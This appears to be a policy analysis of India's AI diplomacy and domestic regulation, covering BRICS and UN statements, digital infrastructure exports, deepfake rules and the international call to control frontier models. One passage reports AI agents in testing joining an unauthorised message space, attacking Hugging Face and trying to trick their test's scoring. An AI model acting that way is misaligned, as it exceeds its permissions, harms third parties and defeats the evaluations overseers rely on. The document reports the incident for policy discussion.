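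According to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), BRICS leaders called for more international cooperation to improve access to AI resources, promote trustworthy AI and reduce risks. They noted a BRICS centre that helps manufacturers adopt digital technology, and a proposal for another centre on smart electricity grids and energy storage. They also want their patent and copyright offices to work together on AI.

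One passage on intellectual property could make sharing harder. The leaders want fair payment for the owners of material used in AI training, and they recognise the danger that developers will misappropriate or misrepresent knowledge and heritage that are poorly represented in datasets. A community that records its stories for a shared language collection may reasonably want payment or a say in who uses them. Either would protect the speakers but make a free public dataset more expensive to produce.

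The BRICS leaders also committed to carrying out their 2025 statement on governing AI, in which they said that global governance of AI must "operate under national regulatory frameworks" and respect sovereignty. This comes closer to Jaishankar's position that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem than anything in the Summit declaration, which mentions national sovereignty only in passing.

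BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so a lot depends on which country chairs it. China will be the chair in 2027. Since September, the group has mainly produced more statements. In October, members' parliamentary delegations backed fair access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

### Which declaration Jaishankar cited

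At the session on AI and maritime security, Jaishankar said that the "New Delhi Declaration" emphasised democratic access to AI resources. IANS reported that he meant the BRICS text, but his post on X does not mention BRICS, and his wording fits the other declaration better.

| Jaishankar's post | Heading in the Summit declaration | BRICS declaration, as reported by webindia123 |
|---|---|---|
| "democratic access to AI resources" | Democratizing AI Resources | Improve access to AI resources |
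| "secure and trustworthy systems" | Secure and Trusted AI | Promote trustworthy AI technologies |
| "investing in human capabilities" | Human Capital | Digital literacy, in a separate passage on education |
| "economic growth & social good" | Economic Growth and Social Good | Economic growth and social good |

All four phrases follow headings in the February Summit declaration. Only the last has an equally close match in the BRICS text. The BRICS drafters probably borrowed it from the summit, since they also repeated its themes of science and energy efficiency. The Summit declaration was also the natural one for Jaishankar to cite beside his co-chair, the foreign minister of Greece, which endorsed that declaration but does not belong to BRICS.

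IANS therefore almost certainly named the wrong declaration. Jaishankar was citing language that the United States and all of the EU had accepted, but the mistake makes his remark look like the position of a bloc that includes China and Russia and excludes the West.

### India's record with digital public infrastructure

India's exports of identity and payment systems are the best test of whether it can share technology on a large scale. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN presents these systems as a way for other countries to "leapfrog traditional development challenges". By late 2025 the Indian government counted agreements on digital public infrastructure with 23 countries, but many of these cover only the exchange of experience.

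India has gone furthest with identity, through a project that its government does not run. The International Institute of Information Technology in Bengaluru began building MOSIP, an open-source identity platform, in 2018 with money from the Gates Foundation and other foundations. MOSIP draws on experience with India's own identity system but is separate software that a country can run and change itself. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have built national systems on it, and more than a dozen other countries have tested or adopted it.

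More than 80 million Filipinos had registered for the national ID by 2024, but tens of millions were still waiting for a card. The central bank ended its contract with the company that printed the cards, and the government turned to paper and digital versions. Ethiopia had registered more than 20 million people for its own ID by late 2025, against a target of 90 million. The World Bank is supporting Ethiopia's project with $350 million, more than twice what India has pledged to its UN development fund over a decade.

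India took a more direct role in Sri Lanka and had less success. In 2022 it agreed to fund a digital identity system there with a grant of ₹300 crore (about $33 million). Sri Lanka's economy was collapsing at the time, and its government later changed. The terms reserved the main contract for Indian companies, which led opposition politicians to warn that Sri Lankans' data would end up in India. At the end of 2025, Sri Lanka had still not begun issuing the new digital IDs.

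India's instant-payment system, UPI, works in seven other countries by the Indian government's count: Bhutan, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Mauritius, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and France. In most of them, it mainly lets Indian visitors pay some shops by phone. This is useful to tourists and shopkeepers, but it does not give the host country its own payment system.

Namibia, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago went further in 2024 by signing agreements with the international arm of India's payments corporation to build domestic payment systems using Indian technology. Each then had to connect its banks, write rules for fraud and disputes, and persuade people to switch from cash or cards. Brazil's central bank built its own system, Pix, which most Brazilian adults now use, so a large developing country may not need India's help.

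These projects suggest that India is good at producing designs other countries can reuse. Progress has depended more on local administration and money than on the software. Most of the money did not come from India.

### The Partnership Fund and the solar alliance

India set up the India-UN Development Partnership Fund in 2017 and pledged $150 million over ten years. The UN Office for South-South Cooperation manages the fund, which pays for projects that developing countries propose in fields such as health, water and disaster recovery. The Permanent Mission counts about 93 projects in 66 countries, which is a wide reach for such a small fund.

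The pledge averages about 1.6 million dollars per project. This is a rough figure, because the 93 projects appear to include some from a smaller fund that India runs with Brazil and South Africa. At 30,000 to 50,000 dollars per chip, an average project could buy 30 to 50 GPUs, with nothing left for electricity or staff. The same amount could pay for a useful collection of speech recordings in a neglected language, which seems a much better use of this fund.

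The International Solar Alliance is a more ambitious precedent. India and France launched it in 2015, with headquarters near Delhi, and more than 100 countries have joined. It aims to mobilise $1 trillion of investment in solar power by 2030. The Permanent Mission describes it as an example that countries can build on through partnerships and a mix of public and private finance.

The alliance has trained technicians, helped governments write solar policies, and paid for small demonstration projects in poor countries, typically with grants of about 50,000 dollars. It is also building a guarantee fund to reduce risk for lenders in Africa. India's direct lending has been far larger. In 2018 it announced 1.4 billion dollars in credit for 27 solar projects in 15 countries. The United States joined the alliance in 2021 and announced its withdrawal in January 2026.

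Solar power has spread quickly in the Global South since 2015, mainly because Chinese factories made panels very cheap. Pakistan, which has stayed out of the alliance, imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mostly because households and businesses wanted to avoid expensive grid electricity. Cheap Chinese models may likewise do more to widen access to AI than any organisation. An alliance could still help provide what the market does not, such as training for officials or data in small languages.

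### What China, the United States and Saudi Arabia offer

Two weeks before Jaishankar spoke at the UN, Chinese President Xi Jinping used a visit to New Delhi to propose AI cooperation among BRICS countries. On 12 September he proposed an initiative on using AI in industry, according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). The next day he proposed an open-source AI community, in which members would cooperate on language models and China would provide training. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) also lists a cloud platform for digital skills, help with smart factories, and an alliance for training engineers.

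Xi also invited BRICS countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing has set up with nearly 30 members. The BRICS declaration did not explicitly endorse his pitch, according to a summary of a Japan Times article, *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.* The omission is weak evidence that the leaders rejected it, because they adopted the declaration the day before he proposed the open-source community. India had not responded by that evening, according to Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026).

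China can offer much better models than India can, and countries are already downloading them. It has less to offer in chips because its own companies are short of advanced ones. The Japan Times summary mentions official Chinese commentary that favours restricting access to the most powerful features of AI models. If Beijing follows that advice, its partners may not get the best models through the open-source community.

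The United States wants other countries to buy a complete AI system. Under an executive order of July 2025, groups of American companies can propose export packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government promises to support the packages it selects with diplomacy and loans or guarantees from its export and development banks. A buyer could get a working system quickly, with frontier models and a smoother path to an export licence, which neither India nor China can provide. But it would depend on the United States for almost every layer of the system.

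Saudi Arabia's offer is narrower. IANS reported that Saudi representatives at the General Debate described work on an international network of AI capacity-building centres and a centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia has more money to spare than most Global South countries, and it is building large data centres with American chips. Students at the capacity-building centres could benefit greatly from some of that computing power, but so far the plan is about training and research.

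*Xi's open-source AI pitch* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes India's position as a path between Washington and Beijing. A smaller country could combine the different countries' offers more easily than this suggests. It could run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, connect it to an identity system built on Indian software, and send officials to Riyadh for training. It would need enough skilled people to make the parts work together.

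### Unequal partners and rivals

Few countries in the Global South have models or compute to lend, so cooperation would mostly flow in one direction. This gives India and China a great deal of influence over what the others receive. Smaller countries can ask for something in return, because they have languages, public records and places to test services that the larger ones lack. They also have votes at the UN, where India wants a permanent seat on the Security Council.

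BRICS has already tried one way of limiting this inequality. Its New Development Bank gives its five founders equal shares, although China's economy is larger than the other four combined. A fund for AI could adopt the same rule. But equal shares would not help countries outside the bank, and the founders are among the largest economies in the Global South.

India and China make difficult partners. Their soldiers fought a deadly clash on the disputed border in 2020, after which India banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps. Relations have improved since, but India has little reason to strengthen an AI organisation based in China, or China to promote India as the voice of the Global South. The two could easily end up sponsoring separate catalogues, training centres and standards, and asking smaller countries to attend both sets of meetings.

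BRICS is also divided over matters unrelated to AI. When its foreign ministers met in May 2026, differences over the Middle East prevented a joint statement, so India issued a chair's statement instead. lcbackerblog's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) reproduces it, including members' reservations on paragraphs about Gaza and the Red Sea. By September the leaders had settled enough of these differences to adopt their declaration unanimously, according to webindia123's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration calls for stronger people-to-people ties* (2026). The group can evidently agree on broad language about technology, but a dispute over a war could still delay a budget or a new institution.

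Companies can do some of this work without waiting for governments. Sarvam sells access to Chinese models on Indian computers even though India has not accepted Xi's offer. Open weights allow that kind of cooperation because sharing a model requires little trust, far less than running a joint cluster or pooling health records would.

### Money and dependence on India

India's Partnership Fund averages about 15 million dollars a year, which has to cover every kind of development project. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund of 3 billion dollars to help developing countries with AI skills, data and compute. That one-off target is about 200 times India's yearly amount, and governments have not yet met it. The New Development Bank has far more money, but it mostly makes loans, which suit a data centre with paying customers better than a free dataset.

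The lack of money matters less for the cheapest kinds of sharing. A few million dollars can pay for adapting a model or recording a language, and a published dataset costs little more when 20 countries use it than when one does. India could therefore make a useful start with its existing fund, as long as it did not promise every country its own AI ecosystem.

Depending on India would also carry risks. In March 2021, during its second wave of COVID-19, India suspended most vaccine exports, and the international scheme that supplied poor countries lost one of its main sources for months. India had a strong reason to vaccinate its own people first, and it would have a similar reason to take back lent GPUs if its companies or armed forces suddenly needed them.

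India's defenders can answer that software is different from vaccines, because a country that has copies of MOSIP's code, model weights or datasets can keep using them whatever Delhi decides. This is a good answer for the parts that can be copied, but a weaker one for maintenance, since a ministry without its own engineers will still need the company that installed the system.

Sri Lanka's experience suggests that before a smaller country accepts Indian help, it should ask to hold its own copies of the code, weights and data, to keep the data under its own law, and to be free to hire a company from any country to maintain the system. India would lose little by offering these terms, apart from a protected market for its companies.

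## How India proposes to reduce the risks of AI

Jaishankar gave his fullest account of AI's risks on 25 September 2026, at the session on AI and maritime security that he co-chaired with the Greek foreign minister, Gerapetritis. India and Greece organised the session as a side event to the General Assembly, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai. Ministers cannot adopt a UN text at a side event.

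### Why the same tools protect and endanger ships

Jaishankar told the meeting that AI could improve surveillance at sea, search and rescue, disaster response and port protection, according to Open Magazine's *AI Can Protect Ships—and Target Them* (2026). He also said it could help hostile actors carry out reconnaissance, look for weak points, and mount cyber operations against ships, communication networks and undersea infrastructure.

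Both lists describe much the same capabilities. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a model trained on normal traffic can flag a vessel that goes silent or leaves its route. A coastguard could use the alert to find a smuggler or a crew in trouble, but an attacker could use it to choose a target. Likewise, software that finds flaws in a port's network helps the port only if its engineers run it before attackers do. Developers can't easily remove the dangerous use without losing the helpful one. Governments can influence who gets such tools, which data they draw on and how quickly owners repair the flaws they find.

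Jaishankar called for an approach that "enables innovation while remaining conscious of its security implications". India could try this at an information centre near New Delhi that its navy has hosted since 2018 and that has 12 partners. If the centre adopted AI analysis, it would have to decide which partners see the underlying data and which see only alerts. It would also need to log searches, test whether false ship positions can cause errors in the analysis, and give ports time to fix flaws before anyone publishes them. These steps take time and money, so a sensible policy would exempt low-risk uses such as planning a route around a storm.

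According to IANS, Jaishankar called in general terms for more transparency, confidence-building, technical cooperation and exchange of good practice, within the framework of the UN Charter and the law of the sea. Gerapetritis, who was also worried about technology with both peaceful and hostile uses, wanted licensing, supervision and penalties, and an international body to monitor AI. Unlike licensing, which is meant for states that do not want to cooperate, Jaishankar's measures work among states that already do.

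Jaishankar's most specific warning was that autonomy raises questions of "attribution, accountability & escalation". For example, if an uncrewed vessel rammed a patrol boat, the boat's navy would have to work out whether someone ordered the attack, the software failed or a third party took over the controls. If other automated systems were already reacting, its officers might have only minutes to decide. Jaishankar did not propose a rule, such as keeping a human in charge of any decision to use force.

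India raised AI again on 29 October, when its UN ambassador, P. Harish, told a Security Council debate convened by Greece that AI and maritime security were priorities for India's bid for a Council seat in 2028–29, according to IANS's *AI, maritime security priorities in India's pursuit of UNSC election* (2026). Milwaukee Sun's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI risks, maritime security at UN* notes that Jaishankar also signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime on the day of the September session. The treaty would make it easier for police to get electronic evidence from other countries, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and India's signature does not count as one.

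### Loss of control

Jaishankar also named misuse, bias and a loss of mutual respect as risks that week, but he did not name loss of control, in which a capable system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Loss of control was a central concern that week for those who wanted international limits on frontier models, including the leaders of Norway and Finland. Jaishankar came closest to it when he spoke about autonomous ships, but his concern there was how states would react to an incident.

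His government had already recognised the risk. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists "loss of control over AI systems" as a risk, along with cyberattacks, discrimination and threats to national security. The committee behind the guidelines recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors.

That would help if, for example, an electricity company put an AI agent in charge of switching, but it would do nothing about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it in another country. India has no frontier developer, which may be why its officials think mainly about how AI is used. Jaishankar may also have left out the risks of testing for a diplomatic reason, because the more dangerous frontier models are in themselves, the harder it is to argue that each nation should set its own limits.

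### What binds whom in India

India has no general AI law. It has voluntary guidelines, a small research institute, detailed rules for online platforms, and older laws on computers and personal data.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Nobody | A company's decision to follow them | Nobody |
| AI Safety Institute | Nobody | A research project, or a developer's consent to a test | Nobody, since it only advises |
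| Synthetic-media rules, February 2026 | Online platforms, including services that generate media | Realistic synthetic content, a complaint or an official order | The IT ministry and the courts |
| Information Technology Act, 2000 | Platforms, organisations hit by cyberattacks, and anyone who commits a listed offence | An offence, a blocking order or a cyber incident | Police, courts and the national cyber-response agency |
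| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Organisations that process personal data, with wide exemptions for the state | The processing of personal data, or a breach | The Data Protection Board |

The IT ministry, MeitY, released the AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. Under one of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", responsible innovation should come before caution, other things being equal. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the approach as a mix of new institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal" instruments. Techno-legal instruments build rules into the technology, for instance by making an image generator write a marker into every file.

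The action plan starts with a governance group, an expert committee, an Indian method of classifying risks and voluntary commitments from industry. A working national database of AI incidents, common standards and amendments to existing laws come later, and new laws come last. PIB's explainer acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that it is unclear how to divide liability among developers, the companies that deploy their systems and users. A hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic model may therefore not know whether it or the developer would have to pay an injured patient.

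The AI Safety Institute's job is to do research, draft standards and test systems, according to MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The government announced the institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. The IndiaAI Mission has since funded projects on detecting deepfakes, measuring gender bias in farming models and testing language models for security flaws. Developers don't have to give the institute access to their models. It can download and test Sarvam's weights, but to test a closed American model it needs the developer's voluntary cooperation or the same paid access as any customer.

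The institute also has little money. The mission's ₹20 crore for safe and trusted AI is about 440,000 dollars a year, which would pay about nine researchers 50,000 dollars each and leave nothing for compute. Britain gave the body that became its own institute an initial £100 million, more than 50 times the Indian total. The real gap is smaller because universities in the Indian network pay their own professors, but the budget is still too small to test every new frontier model.

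The synthetic-media rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, are much stricter. They cover audio, images and video that a computer has made or altered to seem real. Services that generate such content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed a lasting marker that identifies its origin. Platforms with more than five million users in India must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. Routine editing, such as colour correction, is exempt.

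Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or an authorised official, down from 36. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that stops courts from holding it responsible for what its users post. This is a serious threat to a company with hundreds of millions of Indian users, but a company that releases an unsafe model faces no equivalent threat.

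The older laws fill some of the gaps. Directions issued in 2022 require organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. They do not clearly cover damage that an AI system causes without being attacked. The data protection law carries fines of up to ₹250 crore (about $28 million), but the government took more than two years to issue the rules for implementing it, and most of a company's duties begin only in May 2027. The law also exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which includes much of what developers collect from the web.

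### No duty to test a frontier model

None of these instruments requires anyone to test a frontier model before releasing it in India. A company that offers an image generator must take steps to stop it from producing certain illegal content, but it does not have to test whether its latest model can break into computer networks, or show the results to the government.

India briefly tried a stronger measure in March 2024, when MeitY told platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Startups and investors objected that this would give officials a veto over new products. Two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead. This episode probably explains some of the caution in the 2025 guidelines. It also shows that a badly drafted rule can discredit a reasonable idea. The advisory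 had no threshold to separate a frontier model from a student's chatbot, and no test that a developer could pass.

The closest current proposal covers only the telecom industry. In October 2026 the telecom regulator suggested that telecom companies should have risk policies for AI, obtain approval before using it, and report serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). Comments were due by 27 November. Such a rule would apply when an operator wanted to use a model to run part of a phone network, but not to the model's public release.

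### A fake video two days before a vote

To see how the rules work, suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday an anonymous account posts a synthetic video of a candidate falsely announcing her withdrawal from Thursday's election.

The labelling rule fails first. A commercial video generator might have marked the file, but whoever made this video used an open-weight model on a home computer and told the platform it was real. The platform is supposed to check, but its detector may miss a good fake, especially after someone has compressed or re-recorded it.

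The candidate's staff notice the video at 9 p.m. and complain to the platform. Because the video impersonates her, the rules give the platform two hours to act on her complaint, compared with three hours after a government order. She can also go to the election authorities or the police, who can ask an authorised official to issue such an order. If a rival party has shared the video, the Election Commission's instructions give that party three hours to take it down after being told about it.

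If the audience doubles every half-hour, it is about 1,000 times as large as at the start when the platform removes the video at 11 p.m. By then, people have also forwarded copies on WhatsApp, which cannot search for them because it cannot read encrypted messages. The candidate's best remedy is then to post a denial and hope that television channels carry it.

The legal remedies come much later. Impersonating someone online to cheat carries up to three years in prison under the Information Technology Act, but the police first have to identify the person behind the account, who may be abroad. The candidate also has 45 days after losing to ask the High Court to annul the result. Her case fits Indian election law well, because the law treats a false statement about a candidate's withdrawal as a corrupt practice. But she would normally have to prove that the video was published by the winner,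 the winner's agent or someone acting with their consent, so a video from an anonymous supporter acting alone would not usually be enough.

On the evening before Maharashtra's state election in November 2024, accounts of the Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs India, posted audio clips in which opposition politicians seemed to discuss using bitcoin to pay for the campaign. Fact-checkers found that several clips were probably AI-generated. The opposition complained to the Election Commission and the police, but voting started the next morning. The shorter deadlines of 2026 would help in a case like this, but only if officials were willing to act against the ruling party.

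Quick removal also makes it easier to suppress genuine videos. If the video had been real and embarrassing, the candidate could have called it a deepfake, and a platform with two hours to decide would have been tempted to take it down. The uploader could appeal to the platform and then to a government-appointed committee, but the committee has 30 days to decide, and the election would be over by then.

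### The case for light regulation

In July 2026, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said he wanted guardrails that AI platforms must follow, but that "regulation shouldn't stifle innovation" (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). Rules could be harder to comply with for a company like Sarvam, which has far fewer lawyers than Google. The reaction to the 2024 advisory suggests that startups took this danger seriously, although it does not show how much business they would have lost under it.

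The government has also argued that most AI harms are already illegal. Fraud laws apply even when the voice on the phone is synthetic, and banks are accountable to the central bank for the software they use. Evidence on elections gave some support to waiting before adding new AI rules. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected messages from WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh in late 2023 and found generative AI in only about 1% of the 1,858 most viral messages. But their data predates the convincing video generators of the past two years, so the share could be much higher today.

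India's limited capacity to regulate AI may be the best argument for restraint. A licensing system needs engineers who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and India has funded very few of them. A regulator that can't evaluate models will either approve everything or delay products for no good reason. The slow start of the data protection law suggests that an ambitious AI act could change nothing for years after it passed.

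None of this is a strong argument against testing frontier models. The European Union applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, about 14 times what Sarvam used for its largest model. A similar threshold in India would fall on a few foreign companies that already run such tests, and the government could begin by asking for their results. Some companies might release models later in India as a result, but few would want to stay out of such a large market for long.

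### What the critics say

Critics of the government's approach want different things. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article published a week before the maritime session, urges India to legislate on AI safety and set an example for other emerging economies. Digital-rights groups are more worried about the rules India already has. The Internet Freedom Foundation, based in Delhi, warned in February that a three-hour deadline leaves no time for proper human review and pushes platforms to remove too much. It argues mainly from how short the deadline is, because platforms publish too little information for outsiders to count wrongful removals.

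These criticisms are more compatible than they first appear, because India regulates the building and selling of AI models lightly but regulates what people post heavily. Officials can have a video removed within hours but cannot require a developer to reveal what a model can do.

A third criticism concerns the government's own use of algorithms. The state of Telangana used a system that linked official databases to decide who was too well off for subsidised food. In 2024 The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, reported on families who lost their rations because the system had matched them with the wrong records, such as those of a car owner with a similar name. When the Supreme Court ordered a recheck, officials found that at least 7.5% of the cancelled cards they examined belonged to eligible families. The system was far simpler than a modern language model, but the case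 is good evidence against relying on existing law, because the families had legal rights and still went without subsidised food for years. The guidelines would not have helped them, because they are not binding on government departments or companies.

### The government changes its mind

The government has moved towards its critics' position. In December 2025 it told parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. By July 2026 Krishnan was saying that existing laws had dealt with the first problems but that a dedicated AI law might be necessary (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month.

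The paper would cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Vaishnaw also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility", which suggests relying more on duties that companies carry out themselves than on government testing. On 23 October he said that the risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

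In the same speech he asked the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating AI. Indian officials often count India among these countries, but most of the governments Jaishankar had addressed a month earlier would have to accept tests designed by others.

The paper had still not appeared on 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). That may mean officials now take frontier models more seriously than they did in 2025. But new models come out every few months, so waiting for the technology to stabilize would delay the paper indefinitely.

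## National choice and international control of frontier models

On 21 September 2026, five days before Jaishankar's General Debate speech, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for international control of the most capable AI models. Jaishankar tied a national AI strategy to the nation's own goals and named no outside limit on it. The appeal calls for outside limits, but only on frontier models.

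They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got round safeguards during testing and broken into real computer systems. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) describes the best-known case. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had joined a message space they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

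Both companies are American, so this was not strictly a case of one country harming another. But developers in many countries, including India's Sarvam, keep models on Hugging Face.

### The three demands

The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. In practice, a developer would give outside experts a finished model some weeks before release. The experts would try to make it break into computers, help with a biological weapon or evade a shutdown. They would also need to test it without its safeguards, because criminals who steal or download a model can remove them. The signatories ask for "sufficient access" because evaluators cannot run that second test if they can only type questions into the finished product.

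Only a government can make such tests mandatory, since a company can abandon its own protocol when a competitor gets ahead. A rule that applies at release may also take effect too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any deployment, during the kind of testing such a rule would require.

The signatories want governments and regional organisations to adopt common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Common standards would let India rely on a test carried out in Singapore instead of repeating it. If an agent escaped from a test in one country through a flaw in widely used software, a report could help engineers elsewhere fix the flaw before another agent found it. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as serious, who receives the reports and how to keep the details from attackers. The signatories also want governments to make sure that countries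 in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, but the call includes no money for this.

The most ambitious demand is that UN member states explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification would be easiest for the largest training runs, because a frontier cluster uses so much power that satellites or a power company would detect it. The 1,024 chips that can train a mid-sized national model need less than 2 megawatts and fit into an ordinary commercial data centre. Inspectors looking for big clusters would therefore work mostly in the United States and China.

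Convening states is a much weaker measure than a ban, and the signatories asked states only to "explore" such an institution. They did not set thresholds or say what a meeting could decide, so a government could attend and still let its developer release the model.

### Who signed

The 21 September list includes leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed, as did the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates and the prime minister of Singapore. The last three countries are rich, but they usually negotiate alongside developing countries at the UN. The president of Kazakhstan and the foreign minister of Türkiye also signed, and their countries belong to the Global South on a looser definition. The list had grown to 26 countries by 25 September, according to Perspektif,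 which notes that the call is not binding.

India, the United States and China were not among the first signatories. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Britain, France and Japan had not signed by 22 September either. India does not appear to have signed later or explained its absence.

We can infer little about India's view from this silence. France joined on 23 September, a day after Stanciuc listed it among the absentees, and Britain and Japan signed a similar text in November. India has also accepted much of the reasoning behind the call before. According to the UK government, it endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which countries agreed that substantial risks may come from misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems in controlling it. In May 2024 India signed a ministerial statement in Seoul on severe risks, such as terrorists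 using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia signed it too, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reports the call alongside Jaishankar's remarks of 22 September and says that India asked Global South countries to use their existing platforms to raise their concerns. This hints that India may see little need for a new institution. But the signatories also want states to build on existing mechanisms, so the two positions may differ little.

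Several signatories, including Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, are building national models. Nine days earlier, South Africa and the Emirates had also joined the BRICS declaration, which recommitted members to governing AI under national regulatory frameworks. These governments evidently saw no contradiction between the two positions, which was easier because both texts are vague and non-binding.

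### Why national choice may not be enough

Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, spoke in the General Debate on the same day as Jaishankar. He said companies in only two major countries hold most of the world's AI patents, and asked for common safety requirements for the most capable models. "Whenever power becomes global, responsibility must become global, too," IANS quotes him. Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesaußenminister Wadephul fordert mehr gemeinsame Verantwortung für KI* (2026) reports that he wanted the UN to take on more of this responsibility. ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that he criticised voluntary pledges by AI companies and called for testing before release and a duty to report security flaws.

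Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize said that national legislation alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. Belize has about 400,000 people and no frontier developer. It can ban a dangerous model at home, but the ban would not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack a Belizean bank.

The underlying difficulty is that a government which allows a release bears only part of the harm. Suppose a release brings a country benefits worth *B* and causes expected damage of *H* worldwide, of which a share *s* falls on the country itself. A government that looks only at its own interests will allow the release whenever

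*B* > *s* × *H*

If a country has 2% of the world's vulnerable computers, expects benefits of 200 million dollars and ignores effects elsewhere, it will accept a release that causes 5 billion dollars of damage, because its own share of the damage is only 100 million. People in other countries would also benefit from the model, so their net loss might be well below the remaining 4.9 billion. But the government has no reason to count their losses or their benefits.

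This argument applies to every country with a capable developer, above all the United States and China. For now, India would mostly gain from tests on frontier models, because foreign companies would have to submit to them and Indian banks, ports and power companies would be among those protected.

### Why countries outside the room are wary

Briceño also warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". The warning resembles Jaishankar's complaint about global institutions, and it shows why a small country might want international rules and still distrust the people who write them.

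The formula is also an argument against international rules. If a few leading powers restrict a type of model, they gain most of the security they wanted, while countries that had no part in the decision lose a cheap tool they had hoped to use. The leading powers have little reason to consider that loss.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a device before 1967. India called the treaty discriminatory and has never joined. After its first test in 1974, supplier countries tightened their export rules, and India remained largely shut out of nuclear trade until 2008. A similar rule for AI could let companies that already have frontier models keep them while making it hard for anyone else to catch up.

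By contrast, India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same prohibition to every member, from the start. It declared its stockpile and destroyed it under international inspection by 2009. Two treaties are a small sample, but India's responses to them suggest that it objects more to unequal rules than to inspection.

The same rules can burden latecomers more heavily. If an independent evaluation costs $1 million, it adds 0.25% to the cost of a $400 million frontier model but 10% to that of a national model with a $10 million compute bill. The call applies only to frontier models, so most national projects would avoid this cost for now. Whether they continue to avoid it will depend on where the threshold is set.

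Many of the most experienced evaluators work in the United States and Britain, so an Indian company might have to show its unreleased model to a foreign government's institute. That institute could learn trade secrets or help its own country's companies. This risk is a good reason to train evaluators in more countries, as the signatories propose, but a weaker reason to do without tests.

The absence of common rules also has disadvantages for these countries. Rules that bind the leading powers can protect national choice in countries that buy access to models. For example, an international process might at least have required the US government to explain its June order against foreign users of Anthropic's best models.

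### Washington and Beijing

By the time Wadephul spoke, US President Donald Trump had rejected stricter regulation of AI, according to ntv. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Yet Trump told the General Assembly that same week that he wanted an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. American policy therefore does not oppose all verification. Washington also restricts who may use American chips, and in June it restricted who could use American models. It mainly objects to letting other governments decide what American companies may do.

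China's language is closer to Jaishankar's. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. It also calls for human control, risk-based testing, and discussion at the UN of an international institution. Those points resemble the Frontier AI call, which China has not signed, possibly because it prefers the cooperation organisation it set up, where it has more influence over the agenda. But equal rights to develop AI would not by themselves make a model built in China or India safe for the other country.

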